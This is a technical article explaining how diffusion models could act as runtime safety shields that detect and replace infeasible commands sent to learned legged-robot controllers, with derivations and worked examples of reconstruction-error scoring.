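# Diffusion models as safety shields for learned controllers

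## Why learned controllers need a check on their commands

A diffusion shield is a proposed safeguard for robots controlled by neural networks. It sits between the source of a robot's commands, such as a person with a joystick or a planning program, and the network that turns those commands into movement. It replaces commands that the network could not carry out without the robot falling or otherwise failing. It identifies these commands using a diffusion model, a type of generative network best known for producing images. The idea combines older work on safety filters, from control engineering, and on out-of-distribution detection, the branch of machine learning that tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data.

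Engineers traditionally derived the control laws of walking robots from simplified equations of motion. A learned controller instead uses a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries out movements and an algorithm adjusts the network to earn more reward. Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network for the Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot that weighs 9 kg. A person sends the command by remote control, setting the robot's target forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The observation is the sensor data, mainly the angles and velocities of the twelve joints and the direction of gravity. The network outputs a new action fifty times a second. Each action is a set of target joint positions, which a simple feedback loop converts into motor torques.

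This arrangement has no way to reject a command. It converts any three input numbers into twelve joint targets, even if the commanded speed is 40 m/s.

### Which commands a controller can carry out

A command is feasible if the controller can carry it out from the present state without failing. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) measured the set of such commands for Cassie, a two-legged robot about the size of a person. Each test command combined a forward speed from −1.1 to 2 m/s, a sideways speed of up to 0.6 m/s either way, and a walking height from 0.65 to 1 m. Speeds varied in steps of 0.1 m/s and heights in steps of 5 cm, which gave about 3,300 commands. If Cassie kept a stable gait for 15 seconds in a high-fidelity simulator, the command went into the feasible command set.

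Two controllers were tested on the same robot with the same procedure. The learned controller handled almost the whole tested range, while an older one, built on a mathematical model of the robot, handled only a bowl-shaped region less than a quarter as large. Feasibility therefore depends on both the controller and the robot, so anyone who retrains the controller has to measure it again.

A command counted as feasible if the robot stayed upright, even if it didn't do what was commanded. Cassie stayed up when commanded to move at 2 m/s, so that command counted as feasible, although the robot only reached about 1.2 m/s.

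A separate limit on each number in a command cannot describe the feasible set, because how fast a robot can turn depends on how fast it is running. A body that moves at speed *v* while turning at rate *ω* accelerates sideways at *vω*, and the ground can supply a sideways acceleration of roughly *μg* at most, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is gravity. The same network made the Mini Cheetah run at 3.9 m/s and spin at 5.7 rad/s, but doing both at once would take 3.9 × 5.7 ≈ 22 m/s², more than twice gravity, and therefore a coefficient of friction above 2. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) reports the same relation, *vω* ≈ *μg*, as the approximate edge of stable running in its experiments. On a plot of speed against turning rate, that edge is a hyperbola, and any box that includes both the fast runs and the fast spins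 also includes corners that no controller could reach. When Margolis and colleagues drew training commands evenly from such a box, with speeds up to 4 m/s and turning rates up to 5 rad/s, learning failed because most of the commands were too hard to earn any reward.

The feasible region becomes more irregular as commands become more complex. *CMP* (Cheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-legged robot with an arm. Each command specifies four upcoming gripper poses with six coordinates each, or 24 numbers in all. The paper describes the feasible region in that space as extremely sparse and fragmented. A small change to one coordinate can force the robot to turn its whole body around, and a controller that has learned to follow a path forwards may still fail on the same path in reverse.

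Then there is the state. The trainers of *S-Cheetah* (2026), a quadruped with a flexible spine, held back the turning command until some time after the forward-speed command, so that the robot could reach a steady run before it had to turn. Surroundings count too. Sitting down is feasible in front of a chair and nowhere else, as Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5*, point out. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025), a humanoid crossing a row of stepping stones landed on a bad foothold because its velocity command pulled slightly to the left, an error that would hardly matter on a floor. So the object of interest is a set that moves with the situation *s*:

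*F*(*s*) = { *c* : the controller, started in *s* and given command *c*, does not fail within *T* seconds }

For Cassie, *T* was 15. A check on commands has to determine many times a second whether the latest command *c* is in the current *F*(*s*).

Whether a command is feasible is a separate question from whether it resembles the training data. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), as is common, the training program draws forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate independently, each between −1 and 1, and holds them fixed for a whole episode. To a controller trained this way, a command of 0.5 m/s straight ahead is familiar and should be feasible. A command of 1.1 m/s is unfamiliar but very probably feasible, since nothing in the physics changes at 1.0. A command of 10 m/s is unfamiliar and infeasible. Machine-learning researchers call inputs unlike a model's training data out-of-distribution,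 or OOD. The term is clear only when the model and data are specified, because a shield contains its own model, whose training data may differ from the controller's. *CMP* uses OOD differently, for commands beyond the controller's competence, regardless of the training data.

A detector of unfamiliar commands may flag both 1.1 m/s and 10 m/s, even though only 10 m/s endangers the robot. It can also pass a command that the controller practised in training but never mastered.

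### Where bad commands come from

Unsafe commands can come from a human operator who asks for too much. Increasingly, though, commands come from other software, such as a planner or a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into motions. Many planners search for the action with the best predicted outcome. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, even without an attacker, such a search tends to favour actions whose outcomes the prediction model is too optimistic about.

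Sensor drift is a less obvious source of bad commands. In the *CMP* set-up, the target for the gripper is a point in the room, and the software computes the command by comparing that point with the robot's estimate of its own position. If the estimate drifts, a sensible target produces an extreme command. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect in simulation on 7,000 trajectories of 13 seconds each. An unprotected controller survived 85.3% of the runs in which the targets lay mostly in front of the robot, as in ordinary use. It survived 4.7% with targets behind the robot and 6.9% with simulated sensor failure. The remaining source is tampering, which *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) surveys for robots that people steer remotely.

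Some learned controllers protect themselves a little. The humanoid in *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) sometimes ignored its commanded velocity near a ledge or a sharp change in height, and Cassie arguably did the same when it moved at 1.2 m/s after being commanded to go 2 m/s. But this caution is a by-product of training, and we cannot determine its limits by inspecting the network.

Ordinary testing can miss the conditions that make a learned controller fail. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network, an adversary, rewarded for making a quadruped fall with small, smoothly varying disturbances. They first tested a simple controller in simulation. Four standard push tests, over 1,000 trials, never made the robot fall, but the adversary, under the same force limit, made it fall every time. Three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics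 also made it fall when given five minutes each with a joystick that controlled pushes and part of the command.

The harder target was a controller that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in caves and tunnels. The adversary could alter the velocity command, the robot's estimate of its own orientation and the forces on its feet, within ranges the team considered realistic. Altering one of these alone never toppled the robot, but altering any two together did, and the team reproduced the combination of command and orientation error on the physical robot. They then retrained the controller with the adversary present in 5% of the simulated runs. The retrained version withstood new attacks, including larger ones, and followed commands almost as accurately as before.

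The result supports checking commands, since bad commands contributed to real falls that conventional tests had missed. But those commands were all mild (at most half a metre per second in any direction), so a shield that checked only the command would probably have let them through. A shield that also checked the state would have received the corrupted orientation estimate.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two simulated quadrupeds lost their balance under optimised disturbances to their observations, and further training against the disturbances restored much of their robustness. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) tests commands more directly, by adding random noise to the velocity command of a two-legged robot walking at 0.5 m/s. At the highest noise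 level, the ordinary controller's success rate fell to 12%, while a controller with adversarial training still succeeded in 73% of runs. Better training is therefore a serious alternative to a shield, or a complement to one, although more than a quarter of the runs at that noise level still failed.

### What a shield does

A shield, or safety filter, checks each of a controller's commands at runtime and replaces those that fail. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a shield into three parts. A monitor checks whether the proposed command preserves safety, an intervention scheme overrides the command if it fails that check, and a fallback is a trusted behaviour, such as a controlled stop, that can keep the system safe on its own. The system stays safe indefinitely, whatever the controller proposes, if it starts in a state from which the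 fallback works, the filter rejects every command that fails the monitor's check, and the fallback always passes that check. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the filter's monitor computes the stopping margin, which is the room that would remain if the vehicle began to brake now. When the margin drops below a threshold, the filter blends braking into the controller's output.

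A shield can miss a danger or intervene when nothing is wrong, and making its monitor stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. Needless intervention annoys people, so the racing-car filter in *Safety with Agency* (2025) is designed to change the driver's actions as little as possible. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* warns that an emergency stop halfway through a dynamic movement on rough terrain may itself make a legged robot fall, so stopping whenever in doubt is not a safe rule for these machines. The fallback deserves as much scrutiny as the monitor. *Physical AI* (2026) also calls for fresh state estimates, corrections that the robot can execute, and a fallback for when a correction cannot be computed.

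Most filters correct a controller's actions, but some correct the commands it receives. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, placed theirs between a quadruped's planner and its walking controller, where it adjusts forward speed and turning rate to avoid collisions. There the filter works with a few meaningful numbers, and the same filter served several walking controllers without retraining. However, it relies on the walking controller to follow the corrected commands. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026), a filter of this type on a simulated humanoid cut the measure of safety violations from 1.0 to 0.23 for a controller trained without safety in mind. The remaining violations occurred because the lower-level controller did not follow the corrected commands exactly.

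Control engineers have several established ways to build the monitor. A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is non-negative on a safe set, and a filter picks the action closest to the requested one that keeps this number from falling below zero. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes how far from failure the best possible control could keep the system from each starting state, which gives the largest set of states from which the system can be kept safe. A predictive safety filter solves a short planning problem at each step and allows an action only if a safe continuation exists. The reference governor is the closest classical precedent for a command shield because it adjusts the command itself until the response stays within the constraints.

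In their classical forms, these methods need a model of the robot's motion and an explicit list of the states that count as failure. The reachability computation also runs on a grid over all state variables, and the grid grows exponentially with their number. The car in Wang and colleagues' running example has five state variables, while Cassie has 40, a position and a velocity for each of its 20 degrees of freedom. Learned variants relax some of these requirements, and one family needs only a black-box simulator, but a designer still has to write down the constraints.

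A shield learned from commands needs a large record of commands that the controller has carried out and the states in which it did so. It needs no equations of motion while it runs. Someone must still decide what counts as failure, but they do so when collecting the data, and the criterion can be as simple as "stayed upright for 15 seconds". A barrier function that satisfies its conditions guarantees safety for the modelled system. The learned shield has no such guarantee, because past successes are only evidence about similar commands.

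One such design, the diffusion shield, uses a diffusion model trained to remove random noise from feasible commands. At run time, the shield adds noise to each incoming command, has the model remove it, and measures the distance between the result and the original. This distance should be small for commands like those in the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. If it exceeds a threshold, the shield uses the same model to sample a feasible command, preferably one close to the request, and sends that to the controller. If the shield finds no acceptable replacement, it switches to the fallback.

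No published experiment appears to have tested this whole arrangement on robot commands, so the evidence comes from tests of its separate parts and from similar systems. The most similar is the command filter in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5*. It uses the robot's recent history to predict which commands would suit the present situation, represents them as four overlapping bell curves in a compressed space, and pulls any outlying command back towards the best-matching curve. A diffusion model would replace the bell curves and could in principle fit a feasible set as irregular as the ones above.

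## Training a diffusion model on feasible commands

Engineers can collect the feasible commands for the shield's diffusion model in a physics simulator, where a fall damages no hardware. They freeze the controller, put the simulated robot in some state, hold one command for a fixed time, and record the state, the command and whether the robot failed. After many trials, they discard the failures and train the model on the remaining commands.

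### Collecting the trials

*Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (Ye, Wang et al., 2026) uses much the same method for a humanoid that can switch between several controllers. Each command has 16 numbers, covering the robot's velocity, the height of its torso and the positions of its hands. For each controller, the team runs simulated trials of 50 steps, or one second, and labels a trial successful if the robot avoids falls and invalid contacts. A classifier trained on all the trials estimates the probability of success for a given state and command. A second model, trained only on the successful trials, is a density model of the motion the robot will produce. A shield needs a density model of the commands themselves, so it can reuse the data and labels but not this model.

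Commands on a real robot change while the robot is moving, and the trials should reflect this. *DiffuseLoco* (Huang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) presents a diffusion model that controls a legged robot's joints directly. To collect its training data, a program picks one of several trained controllers at random, varies the simulated physics, and draws a new command at intervals within each run, so the robot receives many commands mid-stride. If the robot falls half a second after a change, either the old or the new command could have caused the fall. Under the definition of feasibility, every change of command starts a new trial from the robot's state at that moment, and the fall counts against the new command in that state. This rule can wrongly label the old command a success when it had already left the robot in a state where no new command could prevent a fall.

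Recordings of a robot that walks well are a poor substitute for such trials. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes networks trained to simulate a quadruped from 10,000 recorded rows, which contained no falls and only 21 different velocity commands. The networks matched held-out recordings, but at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, and controllers trained inside the networks fell over. Only 12.8% of the commands used to train those controllers were near one of the 21 recorded commands. A density model wouldn't need the falls, since it discards them anyway, but it would need a wider range of commands, because it would assign low density to most commands between the recorded 21.

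### What the labels mean

The length of a trial determines which failures count. Ye and colleagues' trials last one second, and Li and colleagues tested Cassie for 15 seconds, so a command that tips the robot over after three seconds would pass only the shorter test. A shield that checks commands fifty times a second can intervene again long before one second is up, but a short trial is sufficient only if some later command can still save the robot.

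In *CMP*, Cheng and colleagues put this condition into the label. They count a command as safe if some sequence of later commands would keep the robot safe indefinitely. This can't be observed directly, so they train a network to estimate its probability. They compute the training targets backwards through each run, starting from 0 at a failure or 1 if the run reaches its time limit. The target at each earlier step is 80% of the next step's target plus 20% of the network's own estimate for the next state, assuming the safest available command. A fall therefore lowers the targets of earlier commands, but its effect shrinks by a fifth with each step back, to about a tenth of its original size after ten steps.

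A robot that is already toppling at the time limit still scores 1, which is too high. *Learning to Walk With Less* also treats a time-out as an ordinary end to the run rather than a failure. This makes sense for training a controller but needs more care when the result becomes a safety label.

Papers define failure differently. When Li and colleagues trained Cassie's controller, they ended a run if the pelvis dropped below 0.55 m or certain joints of the lower leg hit the ground. *Learning to Walk With Less* ends a run when anything other than a foot touches the ground. Neither test checks whether the robot followed its command. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a stricter test: the average forward speed after a warm-up must be within 15% of the command. Cassie would have failed this test when it was commanded to walk at 2 m/s and reached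 only 1.2 m/s, a shortfall of 40%.

The looser test suits a shield meant only to keep the robot upright, while the stricter one matters if a planner relies on the robot reaching its commanded speed. Ye and colleagues avoid the choice by estimating the probability of staying up and the probability of coming within a tolerance of the target, then multiplying them. This seems the better practice, because an engineer can change the tolerance later without relabelling anything.

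One trial is also a noisy measurement of whether a command is feasible. The humanoid controller in *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) fell in 21 of 1,024 simulated 30-second runs, or about once every 24 minutes of movement. If those falls were spread evenly over time, roughly one in 1,500 one-second trials would include a fall. If a command fails one time in twenty, discarding the failures still leaves 95% of its rows in the training data, so "feasible" there means "often successful".

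### Giving the model the robot's state

A model trained on the commands alone learns their distribution averaged over all the starting states in the data. If the robot is already running in many of those states, the model will assign high probability to a 3 m/s command even when the robot is standing still.

The remedy is to give the network the robot's state along with the command. Huang and colleagues' network receives a short history of sensor readings, commands and past actions. The encoder in *CMP* also receives the state, so that its compressed coordinates describe only what the robot must do to follow the command from its current state.

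Covering more starting states requires more data. Repeating Li and colleagues' grid of about 3,300 commands for a single new starting state would take 14 hours of simulated time. Their high-fidelity simulator ran about ten times slower than real time, so this would take nearly six days if the trials ran one after another. In practice, engineers therefore sample states and commands together at random and rely on the network to interpolate between them.

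### Adding and removing noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version of the method that Huang and colleagues use and that a command shield could take over. Write *x* for a feasible command from the dataset, as a list of numbers. Training corrupts it with random noise *ε*, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate:

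*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ *x* + √(1 − ᾱₜ) *ε*

The number ᾱₜ (alpha-bar) sets the noise level, from 1 (the intact command) to 0 (only noise). Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels, with ᾱₜ falling from 0.9999 to about 0.00004.

Each training step draws a command from the dataset, a level *t* and some noise, and computes *x*ₜ. The network receives *x*ₜ, the level and, in a shield, the robot's state, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. An optimiser then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

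‖*ε* − ε̂(*x*ₜ, *t*, state)‖²

averaged over all these random choices. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean command, because the noising equation can be solved for *x*:

x̂ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

The network used this way is the denoiser. Substituting one equation into the other shows that the squared error in the noise equals the squared error in the clean command multiplied by ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ). Predicting the noise and predicting the clean command therefore have the same best solution at any one noise level, but their total losses weight the levels differently. Ho and colleagues got worse images in early experiments when their network predicted the clean image directly.

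The mean minimizes the average squared error, so an ideal denoiser returns the average of the feasible commands that could have produced *x*ₜ, weighted by their probability. This average may not be feasible when the feasible set has separate regions. For example, if a robot can step to the left or right of a hole, and heavy noise hides which step was the original, the average may be a step into the hole.

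Sampling avoids this by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. At each level, the network estimates the clean command, and the program then draws a slightly less noisy version of the command, consistent with both that estimate and the current *x*ₜ. Ho and colleagues described this step as subtracting part of the estimated noise and adding a little fresh noise, but *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) shows that the two descriptions are equivalent. The early estimates are blurred averages. As the noise falls, the random draws push the sample towards one side of the hole or the other, and later estimates average over that side alone. The final command resembles the training data but need not copy any row of it.

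Huang and colleagues apply this procedure to sequences of joint targets, with the command as an input. A command shield would apply it to the commands instead.

### A worked example with speeds

Suppose a command is a single number, the forward speed measured from the mean of the feasible speeds, and the feasible speeds follow a Gaussian with standard deviation *s* = 0.5 m/s. (From here on, *s* means this standard deviation, not the robot's situation.) About 95% of feasible commands then lie within 1 m/s of the mean.

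The noisy command *x*ₜ is a sum of two independent Gaussian quantities, √ᾱ *x* with variance ᾱ*s*² and √(1 − ᾱ) *ε* with variance 1 − ᾱ. Its own variance is therefore ᾱ*s*² + 1 − ᾱ, and its covariance with the clean command is √ᾱ *s*². When two quantities with mean zero are jointly Gaussian, the average of one given the other is the covariance divided by the variance, times the observed value. The ideal denoiser is therefore

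x̂ = √ᾱ *s*² *x*ₜ / (ᾱ*s*² + 1 − ᾱ)

This is a straight line through the origin, so the denoiser pulls every noisy command towards the mean of the feasible speeds. For a command 1 m/s above the mean, *x*ₜ averages √ᾱ over the noise. Given that input, the denoiser returns 0.96 m/s above the mean at ᾱ = 0.99, 0.69 at 0.9, 0.2 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.1. The pull grows with the noise because the input becomes weaker evidence of the original command, until the denoiser relies almost entirely on the training distribution.

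### In what sense this is a density model

A density model scores how probable each command is under the training data. The training loop above does not compute this score but is related to the density in three ways.

The probability a diffusion model gives to a command depends on every possible path from noise to that command, and there are too many paths to add up. Ho and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, −log *p*(*x*). Apart from terms at the two ends of the noise range, the bound is a weighted sum of the squared errors in the predicted noise at each noise level, with known weights. The loss they recommend sets all the weights to one, so it is a reweighted version of the bound.

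Dropping the weights improved their images. The score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, fell from 13.51 to 3.17, though the bound became slightly worse (3.75 bits per dimension, up from 3.70). The simplified loss gives less importance to the levels with very little noise, where the network learns fine detail. Losing such detail matters little in a photograph, but in a command it could be the tenth of a metre per second that separates a feasible speed from an infeasible one. A shield's designers therefore have more reason to keep the original weights.

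The network's output is also tied to the slope of the density. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, write the same loss in a form whose ideal solution is the gradient of the log density of the noised data:

∇ log *p*ₜ(*x*ₜ) = −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

The gradient points towards more common commands. In the speed example it is −*x*ₜ/(ᾱ*s*² + 1 − ᾱ), and putting this into the formula for the clean command gives the denoiser derived above. But the gradient at one point gives only the slope of the log density there, not the density itself. It also describes the noised commands, whose distribution is smoother than that of the originals.

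To get the height, Song and colleagues replace the random noising process with a deterministic one that has the same distribution at every noise level. For the kind of noise used here, their probability-flow equation is

d*x*/d*t* = −½ β(*t*) [*x* + ∇ log *p*ₜ(*x*)]

where β(*t*) is the rate at which noise enters. Following the equation carries each command along a smooth path to a point in the final noise distribution, whose density is known. The density of the command is the density of that end point, multiplied by the factor by which the path has stretched the space around it. In the speed example the equation simply doubles every command, since it has to turn a spread of 0.5 into a spread of 1. A command 1 m/s above the mean ends at 2, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.054. Twice that is 0.108 per m/s, which is exactly what the formula for a Gaussian with *s* = 0.5 gives.

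Song and colleagues call this likelihood exact, and it can differ a lot from the bound. For one of Ho and colleagues' image models, it was 3.28 bits per dimension, while the bound guaranteed only 3.75 or less, although the two figures use slightly different versions of the data. The likelihood is exact only for the trained model, which may not match the data distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that when the network's gradient is imperfect, a low training loss does not guarantee that this likelihood is close to the true one.

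The random process defines its own likelihood, which nobody can evaluate exactly at a given point. According to the survey *Diffusion Models* (2022), the usual training implicitly maximises this likelihood if the weights are chosen in a particular way. Training directly on the probability-flow likelihood is also possible, but according to *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), it requires solving the equation at every training step, which can take too much computation for large models. Computing the likelihood of even one command takes many passes through the network, which is one reason to score commands by reconstruction error instead.

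### How sampling and coordinates change the density

Even a perfect density model would not measure feasibility alone. Fix the robot's state, and let *q*(*c*) be the density with which the collection program draws command *c*, and *r*(*c*) the probability that *c* succeeds. After the failures are gone, the remaining commands have density

*p*(*c*) = *q*(*c*) *r*(*c*) / *R*

where *R* is the overall success rate in that state. A command can be rare in the training data because it usually fails or because the program seldom tried it, and *p*(*c*) does not separate the two.

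Commands are often sampled unevenly. In *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026), the program that collects data from a frozen controller draws forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate uniformly between −1 and 1, but with probability 0.3 it multiplies the whole command by 0.3. The scaled commands fall in a cube with only 2.7% of the original volume, which makes the density there about 17 times the density outside. A model trained on this data would assign a much lower density to a brisk walk than to a slow one, even if the controller never failed at either. The training scheme in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) favors extreme commands instead. It gives 20% of its draws to combinations of the maximum speeds in all three dimensions and 10% to standing still. If the failed commands from this scheme were removed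 and a density model were trained on the rest, it would assign some of the most extreme commands some of its highest densities.

A shield's designers can write their own collection program and draw commands uniformly, which makes *p*(*c*) proportional to *r*(*c*). This works when a command has only three numbers. A *CMP* command has 24, and its feasible region is sparse and fragmented, so nearly all uniformly drawn commands would fail. The designers would have to start from realistic tasks, and the density would then reflect which tasks they picked.

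The density of a command also depends on the coordinates used to describe it. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the rule for changing variables, under which density falls where new coordinates spread points apart and rises where they squeeze points together. Suppose the feasible commands are spread evenly over forward speed and turning rate, with speeds from 0.5 to 3 m/s. The same commands could be described by speed and curvature, which is the turning rate divided by the speed. The rule then multiplies each density by the speed, so a command at 3 m/s has six times the density of one at 0.5 m/s, even though the robot and the commands are the same.

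Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous ranking score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates in which the density equals that score. In the speed example, replacing each speed with its percentile makes the density flat, so a command 3 m/s above the mean has the same density as the mean itself. The designers of a shield have to choose coordinates, and they cannot judge that choice from the density, although metres per second are a natural choice for speeds in a way that pixel values are not for images.

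Changing the units of a command changes a diffusion model's output, even though it doesn't change how commands rank by true density. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in whatever units the command uses. With speeds in km/h, *s* becomes 1.8, and at ᾱ = 0.5 the ideal denoiser returns 0.76 m/s for the command where it previously returned 0.2 m/s. Ho and colleagues scaled their image data to run from −1 to 1 and chose the noise to match. A command that mixes speeds, heights and angles needs a similar choice of scale for every coordinate.

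Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring each point by the ratio of its density to that of an explicit background distribution, because the effect of the coordinates cancels. For a command shield, the natural background is the sampling density *q*. Dividing *p*(*c*) by *q*(*c*) leaves *r*(*c*)/*R*, the chance of success relative to the average for that state, free of both the coordinates and the sampling scheme. But Ye and colleagues' classifier estimates *r*(*c*) directly, using the failed trials that are left out when training the density model. Anyone who has those failures should probably train the classifier too, and use the diffusion model to generate new commands, which the classifier does not do by itself.

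## Detecting unfamiliar commands by reconstruction error

The shield can use a trained denoiser to score a command by its reconstruction error, without computing the command's density. The commands it can detect this way depend on how the score is calculated, especially the amount of noise.

### The procedure

Write *x* for the incoming command, in the same scaled units as the training data. The shield computes a score in five steps:

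1. Choose a noise level ᾱ and draw random noise *ε*.
2. Add the noise to the command, as in training, to get the noisy command *x*ₜ.
3. Give the network *x*ₜ, the noise level and the robot's current state, and convert its output into an estimate x̂ of the clean command.
4. Record the squared distance ‖*x* − x̂‖².
5. Repeat with fresh noise and at other noise levels, and average the results.

The shield flags a command if its average reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The shield's designers set this threshold from the errors on feasible commands held out of the training data.

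The noise hides part of the command, and the network can fill in what is missing only from its training data and the robot's state. Without noise, an ideal denoiser would return every command unchanged, so the reconstruction error couldn't distinguish feasible commands from infeasible ones.

In the speed example from the previous section (standard deviation 0.5 m/s, with *x* measured from the mean), the ideal denoiser at ᾱ = 0.5 returns x̂ = 0.2*x* + 0.2*ε*, so the error is 0.8*x* − 0.2*ε*. Since the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

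0.64*x*² + 0.04

An ordinary command 0.5 m/s above the mean scores 0.20. A command 2 m/s above the mean (four standard deviations) scores 2.60, 13 times as much. At ᾱ = 0.9, where there is less noise, the formula becomes 0.095*x*² + 0.053, and the two scores fall to about 0.08 and 0.43.

These are averages, and a single noise draw can rank the two commands in the wrong order. At ᾱ = 0.9, with one draw per command, the ordinary command scores higher than the extreme one about one time in twelve. At ᾱ = 0.5, this happens about once in 90,000 tries. A shield that uses light noise therefore needs more draws, although the network can process them in one batch.

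The figures also assume an ideal denoiser. A trained network's training data contains almost no inputs far from the feasible commands, so it extrapolates there, and its training does not ensure that it will pull a wild command back. The risk is greatest at low noise levels, where a wild command is still far outside the range of the training inputs after noise is added.

### Three versions of the score

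The procedure above is one-step reconstruction, which runs the network once for each noisy copy. Full reverse sampling instead runs the model's sampling procedure from the noisy copy and compares the final command with the original, which takes many runs of the network. A third option is the training loss, which compares the network's estimate of the noise with the noise the shield added. It also needs only one run per copy.

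The table below gives the expected scores for an ideal denoiser in the speed example. Each cell lists the score for the ordinary command (0.5 m/s above the mean) first, then the score for the extreme one (2 m/s above).

| ᾱ | One-step reconstruction | Full reverse sampling | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010, 0.015 | 0.019, 0.025 | 0.96, 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.08, 0.43 | 0.15, 0.51 | 0.69, 3.89 |
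| 0.5 | 0.20, 2.60 | 0.40, 2.80 | 0.20, 2.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.24, 3.79 | 0.49, 4.04 | 0.03, 0.42 |

Here full reverse sampling only makes the score noisier. One-step reconstruction returns an average of the possible clean commands, while full sampling returns one of them at random. Sampling instead of averaging adds the same amount to every command's expected score at a given noise level, for example 0.20 at ᾱ = 0.5.

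The training loss is the one-step error multiplied by ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ), which is the same for every command at a given noise level. The two scores can therefore rank commands differently only when the shield averages over noise levels, where the training loss gives more weight to light noise than the one-step error does. In this example, the two commands' training losses differ most at ᾱ = 0.8, where they are 0.50 and 4.25.

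### When an infeasible command scores as familiar

In the speed example, heavy noise seems better because it makes the extreme command stand out most clearly. That conclusion depends on the feasible commands forming a single group.

The robot that can step to either side of a hole is a counterexample. Let the feasible commands be −1 and +1, equally common, and let 0 be a step into the hole. A noisy command must have come from one of the two feasible ones. The odds in favour of +1 are exp(2√ᾱ *x*ₜ/(1 − ᾱ)) to 1, and the ideal denoiser returns the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which works out as

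x̂ = tanh(√ᾱ *x*ₜ / (1 − ᾱ))

At ᾱ = 0.1 the denoiser returns something near 0, so the step into the hole scores about 0.09 and a safe step about 0.90, which makes the infeasible command look far more familiar than the feasible one. At ᾱ = 0.5 the order is still slightly wrong, with 0.39 for the step into the hole and 0.45 for the safe step. The order reverses at about ᾱ = 0.53, and at ᾱ = 0.9 the step into the hole scores about 0.75 and a safe step about 0.004.

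Averaging over noise levels does not necessarily solve the problem. Over the three levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average one-step reconstruction error is 0.41 for the step into the hole and 0.45 for a safe step, which is still the wrong order. Averaging over more levels can be worse. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, only about a quarter of the 1,000 levels have ᾱ above 0.53, so levels that rank the two commands wrongly dominate a plain average over all of them. The training loss does much better because it gives those levels little weight. Its averages over the same three levels are 2.37 for the step into the hole and 0.20 for a safe step.

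Full reverse sampling fails in a different way. It always ends at −1 or +1, so the step into the hole always has a squared error of 1. But after heavy noise, a safe step to the right may come back as a safe step to the left, with a squared error of 4. At ᾱ = 0.1 this happens 45% of the time, so a safe step has an average squared error of 1.80. Taking the smallest error over ten draws instead of the average would fix this example, because at least one draw almost always returns to the correct side. But when a command has 24 numbers, a heavily noised copy could lead to so many different feasible commands that none of the ten draws might be near the original.

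The useful amount of noise depends on the size of the feature the shield has to detect. The shield can detect a gap between feasible commands only if the noise is small compared with the gap. More noise makes it easier to distinguish a command far outside the whole range from feasible ones. If the feasible set is both wide and full of holes, like the one Cheng and colleagues describe in *CMP*, the shield probably needs several noise levels. It would judge each level's score separately against feasible commands before combining the scores.

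### What the image experiments showed

The method comes from work on images, where reconstruction is still the most common way to detect unfamiliar inputs with a diffusion model, according to *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Older reconstruction methods used autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a small code and rebuild it. Designers had to choose the size of the code before training. If it was too small, the network rebuilt even familiar images badly, and if it was too large, the network rebuilt unfamiliar images well.

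In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) pointed out that noise has the same effect as a small code, except that the user can adjust it after training. They reconstructed each image from each of 100 noise levels by full sampling. At each level they measured the squared error between pixels and a second error, LPIPS, which compares the features that a separate image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures. They expressed each error in standard deviations from the average for familiar images at that level, and averaged all 200 values.

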